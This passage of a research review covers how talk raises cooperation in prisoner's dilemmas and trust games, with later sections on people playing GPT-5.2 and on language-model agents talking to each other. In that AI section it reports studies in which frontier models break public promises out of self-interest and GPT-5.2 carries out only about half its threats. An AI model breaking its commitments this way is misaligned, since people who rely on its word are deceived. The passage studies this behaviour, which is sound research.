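A dislike of lying differs slightly from a dislike of breaking promises, because it discourages people from saying something they do not mean, which they can avoid by saying nothing. If people who plan to defect keep quiet for this reason, the speaker's preferences also change the listener's belief. A rise in belief after talk, such as Andres's subjects reported, therefore does not rule out a role for preferences.

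### Talk in one-shot dilemmas

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, talk should have no effect on people who care only about their own earnings. In *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?*, Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024) had 144 people in Potsdam play such a game with T = 80, R = 50, P = 20 and S = 10. Cooperation rose from 44 percent without talk to 64 percent after a five-minute chat with a new partner. In Charness's one-shot dilemma, by contrast, senders broke nearly all their promises to cooperate.

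Two meta-analyses measure the effect of talk by d, the difference in cooperation divided by its standard deviation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found an average d of 1.01. By a standard conversion, an effect of that size would raise cooperation from 50 to about 86 percent. The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21) than for written messages (d = 0.46).

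Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, found that sanctions and communication raised cooperation more than the other features of dilemmas they examined. Their *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* gives an average d of 0.46 for communication (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.59), based on 191 estimates from 76 studies. That corresponds to a rise in cooperation from 50 to about 70 percent. The effect in any one setting could be very different, since the interval for a new estimate runs from −0.69 to 1.62.

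Both averages combine one-shot and repeated games, and neither analysis reports a separate figure for one-shot games. The averages show that talk usually helps, but not how much it helps when the game is played only once. Individual experiments such as Bruttel and Petrishcheva's are better evidence for that.

Jin and colleagues found that talk helped more, on average, when players' interests agreed less. They measured agreement by (R − P)/(T − S), which is 0.33 in Andres's game with S = 70 and 0.10 with S = 0. Their estimate implies that d would be about 0.24 larger in the riskier game, where S = 0. This is a hint that talk does more than help people coordinate, since one might expect coordination alone to help most when interests are close. But people also cooperate more without talk when their interests are close, which leaves less room for talk to help.

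Belief can still matter in a one-shot game if players have a taste for cooperation, θ, as in Kartal and Müller's model. With Bruttel and Petrishcheva's payoffs, a player should cooperate if

θ ≥ 30 + 10(1 − p)/p,

where p is the chance that the partner cooperates. The player needs a θ of 40 at p = 0.5 and 31 at p = 0.9, but never less than 30. Rising confidence could therefore persuade someone with a θ of 35 to cooperate, though it could not persuade someone who cares only about money. The one-shot results show that talk relies on some motive besides earnings, but they leave open whether it creates that motive or gives people enough confidence to act on it.

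### Guilt and the promise itself

Charness and Dufwenberg tested their theory in a one-shot trust game at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A could opt out, which gave both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times in six. Rolling gives A $10 on average, so B lets A down by 10τ dollars by taking the $14. B should roll if 14 − 10γτ ≤ 10, or γτ ≥ 0.4.

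When B could send A a written message first, the share of Bs who rolled rose from 44 to 67 percent. In a version where opting out paid each player $7, it rose from 25 to 49 percent. Messages from A to B did not help, which suggests that Bs had to make a promise themselves. Across both versions, 79 percent of Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of those who could have promised but did not.

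Bs who rolled also thought that As were more likely to expect a roll. In the $5 version with messages from B, those who rolled guessed on average that As put the chance of a roll at 73 percent, while those who did not roll guessed 45 percent. Guilt aversion predicts this difference. But Charness and Dufwenberg asked for these guesses after the choices, and Bs who rolled for some other reason may have assumed that others would expect it.

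They also argue against a fixed cost of lying. After controlling for B's guess, they found no significant difference in how often Bs rolled between those who could send messages and those who could only receive them. But the estimates imply that, among Bs who guessed 60 percent, those who could send messages were about 20 percentage points more likely to roll. The test has too few observations to rule out a substantial effect of the promise itself.

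Fear of the experimenters' disapproval is a less likely explanation. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results when the experiment was repeated under a double-blind procedure designed to remove concerns about reputation.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated a promise from the expectations it creates. He had 192 students in Jena exchange short messages in pairs, and 79 percent of the messages promised a roll. A random draw then gave one member of each pair the choice that B faced in the trust game, with payoffs in euros. The other member, the recipient, made no choice.

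Before the decision, Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new recipient. Deciders knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation, but recipients did not know whether a switch had occurred. A recipient who had received a promise would therefore expect as much from a stranger as from the person who made the promise. The table covers deciders who had promised to roll and gives expectations on a scale from 0 to 1.

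| Recipient | Deciders who rolled | What deciders thought the recipient expected |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| A new person with someone else's promise | 54% | 0.76 |
| A new person without a promise | 52% | 0.62 |

Deciders were 19 percentage points more likely to honour their own promise than someone else's, though they thought recipients expected almost the same in both cases. In Vanberg's linear regression, a 0.04 difference in expectations goes with a difference of only about 2 percentage points in how often deciders roll. Guilt over disappointed expectations therefore cannot account for most of the gap.

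Vanberg's evidence that expectations have no effect is weaker. When someone else had made the recipient a promise, deciders' average estimate of what the recipient expected was 0.76, compared with 0.62 when no one had. The same regression would predict 6 percentage points more rolling from that increase, but the actual difference was 2 points. Only 56 choices involved a recipient who had received no promise, so the rate for that group has a standard error of 7 points. The result is therefore consistent with either no effect or the predicted one.

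The switch also separated deciders from the person they had talked to, so liking might explain the gap. But deciders who had made no promise rolled about as often for the person they had talked to (52 percent of the time) as for a new recipient (54 percent), so two short messages do not seem to have created much goodwill on their own. Longer or face-to-face conversations might, which may be one reason face-to-face talk had a larger effect in Balliet's meta-analysis.

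The recipient could not act, so deciders had no reason to worry about exploitation. Vanberg's experiment thus shows that a promise can raise cooperation when belief about the partner's behaviour plays no part. A roll cost €4, and he paid for one round in eight, so each choice to roll cost 50 cents on average. In the cases above, much smaller promise costs would be enough to make players cooperate: 8 cents in Vienna and 17 cents in Potsdam.

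Most players in those experiments may not have had such a reluctance to break a promise. The promise changed the choices of only about one decider in five, while chat in Vienna raised first-round cooperation by 62 percentage points. Promises may also bind less firmly when both players must act, because someone who suspects that the partner is about to break an agreement may feel free to break it too. In that case, the reluctance to break a promise itself depends on belief about the partner.

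### A higher belief and a more precise one

Talk can also make players surer of what a partner will do without making them more optimistic on average. This added certainty should not change the choice of a player who cares only about expected earnings, because the condition for cooperating depends only on the average value of p. Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 should make the same choice as someone who is sure it is 0.5.

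Talk matters if it reveals which of the two values is right. In the running example at δ = 0.75 with S = 0, the minimum belief is 0.8, so everyone defects at a belief of 0.5. If talk moves half of the players to 0.9 and half to 0.1, the first half will cooperate. With S = 70, the minimum belief is 1/3, so everyone cooperates at 0.5 and the same talk makes the second half defect.

Better information about a partner therefore raises cooperation when players start out too doubtful to cooperate, and can lower it when they are already confident enough. Talk nearly doubled cooperation in Andres's game with S = 70, so it must have done more there than help players tell reliable partners from unreliable ones.

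Bruttel and Petrishcheva model this with a risk that the partner will defect. The risk varies across people around an average μ, and a conversation gives the player a noisy signal z of the partner's own risk. Precision is the inverse of variance. If v is the precision of what the player knew beforehand and w the precision of the signal, the player's new estimate is

(vμ + wz)/(v + w).

The player cooperates if the estimated risk is below a personal limit. As the signal's precision w rises, the estimate changes at the rate v(z − μ)/(v + w)². This rate is negative after an encouraging conversation, so a clearer signal makes the player more willing to cooperate, and the reverse holds after a discouraging one. For example, if μ = 0.5 and v = 1, raising w from 1 to 4 lowers the estimated risk from 0.3 to 0.18 after an encouraging signal of 0.1, but raises it from 0.7 to 0.82 after a discouraging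 signal of 0.9.

Before choosing an action, subjects in the experiment said whether they thought their partner would cooperate and then used a slider to show how certain they were. They learned nothing about their partners' choices until the end.

| | Without talk | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the partner to cooperate | 56% | 76% | 86% |
| Average certainty | 70% | 77% | 89% |
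| Cooperated | 44% | | 64% |

Two thirds of the rise in optimism came before the chat began, when subjects learned that they would be able to talk. The chat itself made subjects more certain and, on average, more optimistic. Bruttel and Petrishcheva had predicted the increase in certainty but no average rise in optimism. During the chat, 21 subjects changed from expecting defection to expecting cooperation, and seven changed the other way.

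After the chat, subjects were surer of what their partner would do, but too optimistic. About 52 of the 144 defected, while only 20 expected their partner to defect. When subjects later estimated the chance that their partner would cooperate, the average was 79 percent, 15 points above the actual cooperation rate.

It is also unclear how much of the rise in certainty is separate from optimism, because a subject who expects cooperation and moves the slider towards "absolutely sure" may just think cooperation more likely. To separate the two, Bruttel and Petrishcheva combined each subject's expectation and slider position into a single percentage, which averaged 83 percent after the chat. They treated the 4-point gap between this figure and the answer to the ordinary percentage question as a lower bound on the increase in precision. But both figures come from after the chat, so the gap does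 not measure a change and could reflect the wording or timing of the questions.

After talking, subjects who expected cooperation cooperated more the more certain they were, as the model predicts. Without talk, subjects who expected defection cooperated less the more certain they were. Bruttel and Petrishcheva conclude that this was also true of pessimists after talk, but their estimate for that case is not statistically significant and rests on just 20 subjects. They suggest that optimism has its effect only with talk because talk makes people care more about the partner's payoff. If so, belief and preferences work together, and the increase in cooperation can't be attributed to either one alone.

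### Designs that could separate the channels

Bruttel and Petrishcheva asked for beliefs before the choice, so people could not adjust their answers to fit what they had just done. But this order does not show that belief caused the choice, because people who already intend to cooperate may expect others to cooperate too.

A stronger design would fix the partner's behaviour. Two players could chat as usual, and then a computer could play for one of them, using grim trigger with a stated probability p, while that player still received the earnings. The other player's promise and any liking for the partner would remain, but talk could no longer change p. Any extra cooperation at the same p would have to come from preferences. Repeating the choice at several discount factors would also measure how strong those preferences are. In the running example, a player who is certain of facing grim trigger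 and still cooperates at δ = 0.4 must value keeping the promise at 3.3 points or more.

Experimenters could separate promises from guilt by using Vanberg's partner switch in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and telling only one player in each new pair about it. The uninformed partner would behave the same way with or without a switch, so the informed player's belief about the partner should stay the same, as should the partner's expectations. The only difference would be whether the informed player had made a promise to that partner.

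Another approach is to let only some members of a group talk, since those left out make no promises. Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025) did this in a public goods game, where each member decides how much to contribute to a common pot. People who generally care about others' earnings cooperated more whether or not they had joined the conversation. More selfish people cooperated if they had taken part. Those left out felt as strongly as the others that the group shared a goal and would reciprocate, so taking part itself seems to have mattered for the more selfish people.

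Researchers can also compare partners whom people trust equally but care about differently. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Karpus and colleagues on games without talk, in which people expected an AI partner to cooperate as much as a human, but cooperated less with the AI and felt less guilt about exploiting it. A difference in belief cannot explain that gap, so adding talk to this comparison would show whether conversation raises cooperation as much when people feel less guilt towards their partner.

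## Talk with and between AI systems

Anwar and Georgalos let people talk to an AI partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They recruited 234 people at two British universities between March and June 2026. Most of them played seven supergames against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and knew that their partner was a chatbot. Anwar and Georgalos took the payoffs (T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0) and δ = 0.8 from Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment but left out its false signals.

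Fifty-four people played the AI without being able to talk to it, 72 could chat with it for three minutes before the first round, and 54 could chat with it for two minutes before every round. The other 54 people played one another, with 40 seconds of chat before every round. The AI had no memory of earlier supergames.

| | AI, no talk | AI, pre-play talk | AI, talk every round | Person, talk every round |
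|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperated, first round | 58% | 92% | 89% | 83% |
| Participant cooperated, all rounds | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Both cooperated, all rounds | 45% | 81% | 83% | 69% |

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment with an AI partner, one conversation raised participants' cooperation by 35 percentage points, and talking before every round added less than one further point. In Dvorak and Fehrler's data, repeated talk added 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later conversations to repair cooperation after a defection, and that the AI rarely defected first, so there was little to repair. The false signals in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment may also explain part of the difference.

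When players could talk every round, both players cooperated 14 percentage points more often if the partner was an AI. But this figure also counts the partner's choices, and the AI cooperated more reliably than people did. Participants' own cooperation was only 8 points higher with the AI (p = 0.051), and 3 points higher in the last three supergames. The tests also treat participants as independent, although those in the human condition played one another, so the p-values overstate the evidence for a gap.

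The two conditions in which people chatted with the AI were run in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, so comparing talk with silence, or the AI with a person, also means comparing two laboratories. Anwar and Georgalos expected this to make no difference because the students and procedures were similar. Within Birmingham, people who talked to each other cooperated 27 points more than people who faced a silent AI, so location alone probably does not explain the effect of talk.

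### Whether belief explains the rise

These payoffs are favourable to cooperation. δ_SPE is 0.35, δ_RD is 0.65, and the minimum belief is

p*(0.8) = (0.2 × 17) / (0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 20 − 7) = 3.4/12.4 = 0.27.

The AI cooperated in the first round of at least 98 percent of supergames without talk, and of 89 to 99 percent with pre-play talk, depending on the supergame. Talk did not make the AI more cooperative at the start, so the rise in first-round cooperation from 58 to 92 percent came entirely from the participants.

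If participants followed the formula, about two in five of those who could not talk must have thought the AI had less than a 27 percent chance of cooperating conditionally. Experience should have corrected such a very pessimistic belief. Yet the reported averages imply that 37 percent of participants still opened with defection in the last three supergames, after meeting at least four AI partners, nearly all of which had opened with cooperation.

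Some participants may have expected the AI to cooperate whatever they did. If the AI either always cooperates or plays grim trigger, defecting gives a higher expected payoff when the chance that it always cooperates is above 9/16, or about 56 percent. In fact, without talk the AI nearly always retaliated after a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. Participants seem to have learned this only partly, since both players cooperated in 34 percent of rounds in the first three supergames and 52 percent in the last three.

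Talk could have corrected this mistake immediately, because 96 percent of the AI's pre-play messages contained a threat to punish defection. Participants may have cooperated after talking because they now expected retaliation, even if they had always expected the AI to cooperate on its first move. Their belief about the partner's strategy would still have changed, but a question about the partner's first move, such as the one Andres asked, would not detect that change.

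Anwar and Georgalos found that talk can raise a person's cooperation even when the partner's opening behaviour does not improve. They did not ask participants what they believed, so their experiment does not show whether talk changed people's beliefs or whether people disliked breaking an agreement. They name asking about beliefs as the natural next step. A sense of obligation could have played a part, since 39 percent of participants' messages in the pre-play chats contained a commitment and 38 percent accepted a proposal.

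Other evidence suggests that such motives can apply to machines. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 study by Niszczota and colleagues in which communication also raised cooperation with language models in one-shot settings. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, belief about the partner cannot by itself make cooperation the more profitable choice.

### Promises, threats and strategies

According to Anwar and Georgalos, players followed 94 to 98 percent of their promises to cooperate conditionally but carried out only half of their threats. They attribute this pattern to the participants, but the figures combine messages from participants and GPT-5.2, and mostly describe GPT-5.2 because it wrote nearly all of these messages. With talk every round, it made about 97 percent of the threats. Participants in that condition stated only 26 rules that the researchers could check against the next move, and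 they followed 22.

The figure for threats may also exaggerate how often the AI was bluffing. It covers 108 cases in which a player made a threat just after the partner defected, and a threat counted as carried out if the player defected in the following round. But a player who threatened to punish the *next* defection could cooperate in that round without having bluffed.

People talking to each other wrote messages with a median length of two words. They made no threats, and only 3 percent of their messages stated a rule for the rest of the game. About 45 percent contained a commitment. Cooperation followed 85 percent of the messages with a commitment and 78 percent of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people evidently did not need a detailed agreement to start cooperating.

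The table gives the estimated percentage of participants using each strategy. The last column combines a strategy that punishes for two rounds with one that repeats a choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

| | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no talk | 40 | 40 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| AI, pre-play talk | 2 | 56 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
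| AI, talk every round | 6 | 12 | 0 | 40 | 42 |
| Person, talk every round | 5 | 28 | 40 | 15 | 12 |

Talk almost eliminated the strategy of always defecting, as it did in Andres's experiment. Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people who can talk every round reciprocate with a person but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. This is less certain, because the two kinds of strategy lead to different choices only after someone defects. With talk every round, only 16 percent of rounds against the AI came after a defection, compared with 28 percent against a person. The difference in the share who always cooperated is also not quite significant (p = 0.06).

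Another problem with reading these estimates as unconditional trust is that when cooperation with the AI broke down in that condition, the participant had defected first 95 percent of the time. The estimates therefore mainly reflect what people did after their own defections, and provide little evidence of how they would respond if the AI defected first.

### Small models talking to each other

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, paired each of four open-weight language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with a copy of itself. The pairs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or one of three other games, and in half of the sessions both models sent a one-sentence message before every round. The models had no information about how many rounds there would be or how likely another one was, so the experiment has no δ from which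 to calculate a threshold.

The main outcome was how often a model changed its action from one round to the next. Messages cut this rate from 63.8 to 18.9 percent, averaged over all four games. The table gives the results for the prisoner's dilemma alone, where T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Model | Switched, no messages | Switched, messages | Cooperated, no messages | Cooperated, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
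| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 13% | 44% | 91% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95% | 24% | 48% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% | 22% | 72% | 82% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52% | 36% | 70% | 80% |

Steadier play can occur without more trust or even more cooperation. A player who cooperates at random 90 percent of the time switches between cooperating and defecting in 18 percent of rounds on average, and so does one who cooperates 10 percent of the time. Here messages made the models both steadier and more cooperative, but that doesn't show that the messages changed the models' beliefs about their partners.

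In Harmony, another of the games, cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, so a player trying to score well doesn't need to predict the partner. Yet without messages, Qwen switched actions 99.8 percent of the time, mostly by alternating between cooperation and defection. Messages cut this to 9 percent. Averaged over the four models, messages raised cooperation by 19 percentage points in Harmony and 23 in the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the gain in the prisoner's dilemma could therefore come from whatever stopped the models from alternating in Harmony, where belief about the partner is irrelevant.

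Lorè and colleagues also replayed recorded games with different text in place of the partner's message and calculated how much each text changed the expected switching rate. For Falcon, four unrelated sentences on subjects such as the colour of the sky reduced the rate by about 5 points, as much as a real message did. For Qwen, a real message reduced it by 13 points and the unrelated text by 7. When the unrelated text appeared as a message from the partner, it increased Qwen's switching rate by 8 points. Qwen's choices therefore depended on what the partner seemed to have written, though any extra text had some effect.

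These results are a poor guide to stronger models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in games without talk, most of which lasted ten rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A small model can also be a poor guide to a larger one from the same company, since OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. Affonso ran the strongest models only once in each setting, so the figures for individual models are imprecise, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

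Talk does not always help stronger models cooperate either. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tested larger models, including DeepSeek-V3, in repeated games with several kinds of message. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents with selfish personalities cooperated in at least 88 percent of final-round choices when they could exchange only numbers, but in 18 percent when they could write in ordinary language. Defection is most tempting in the final round, so the effect may be smaller earlier in the game.

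By contrast, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found cooperation rates of 89 to 95 percent through round 15 among models that could talk and did not know when the game would end. But some models cooperate at high rates without talking, so high cooperation with talk is not evidence that talk caused it.

Models also differ in how reliably they keep their word. GPT-5.2 mostly followed the rules it announced to Anwar and Georgalos's participants, but *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models readily break public promises out of self-interest. A person who has learned to trust one model's promises may therefore be wrong to trust another's.

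### Whether stronger models respond to the discount factor

Anwar and Georgalos cite experiments in which changing the continuation probability, δ, had almost no effect on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Results for later models are more mixed. In tournaments reported in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini cooperated less as the expected length of the game fell, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating.

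*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without talk, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prisoner's dilemma had T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so a player averages 1 point per round from mutual defection and 2 from mutual cooperation. The models averaged 1.10 points in a single round and 1.77 when the game continued with probability 0.8, so they evidently responded to whether further rounds were possible. In their written reasoning, the models most often justified their choices by citing their own payoff and equilibrium play.

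Changing δ from 0.7 to 0.8 or 0.9 made no difference. This is consistent with the formula, because all three values are above both δ_SPE (0.5) and δ_RD (0.67). The minimum belief in this game is (1 − δ)/δ, which is 0.43, 0.25 and 0.11 at the three values. A model that assigned at least a 43 percent probability to its partner playing grim trigger should therefore have cooperated at all three. A test with δ below 0.5, where cooperation should collapse, would have been more informative.

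*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tests a much wider range of discount factors (0.1, 0.5 and 0.99). In its donation game, an agent can give up some of its own payoff to give another agent a larger benefit, and agents can gossip about how others have behaved. Most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose, and the increase was clearest for models trained to reason at length before answering. Because the gossip concerns past behaviour, the experiment does not show how a promise about future behaviour affects the discount factor needed for cooperation.

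Affonso's games are a more extreme test because they had a known final round, the tenth, in which the effective discount factor is zero. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, which suggests either a preference for cooperation or a failure to account for the end of the game. A low discount factor may not prevent such a model from cooperating, and its cooperation may not result from a change in belief.

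Tewolde and colleagues left cheap talk out of their comparison because defecting remains the dominant action even after players talk. This holds for a single round, but in a repeated game above δ_SPE, talk could still affect which equilibrium the models reach. Letting the same models talk before the first round, at discount factors above and below δ_SPE, would show whether talk lowers the discount factor at which they start to cooperate.
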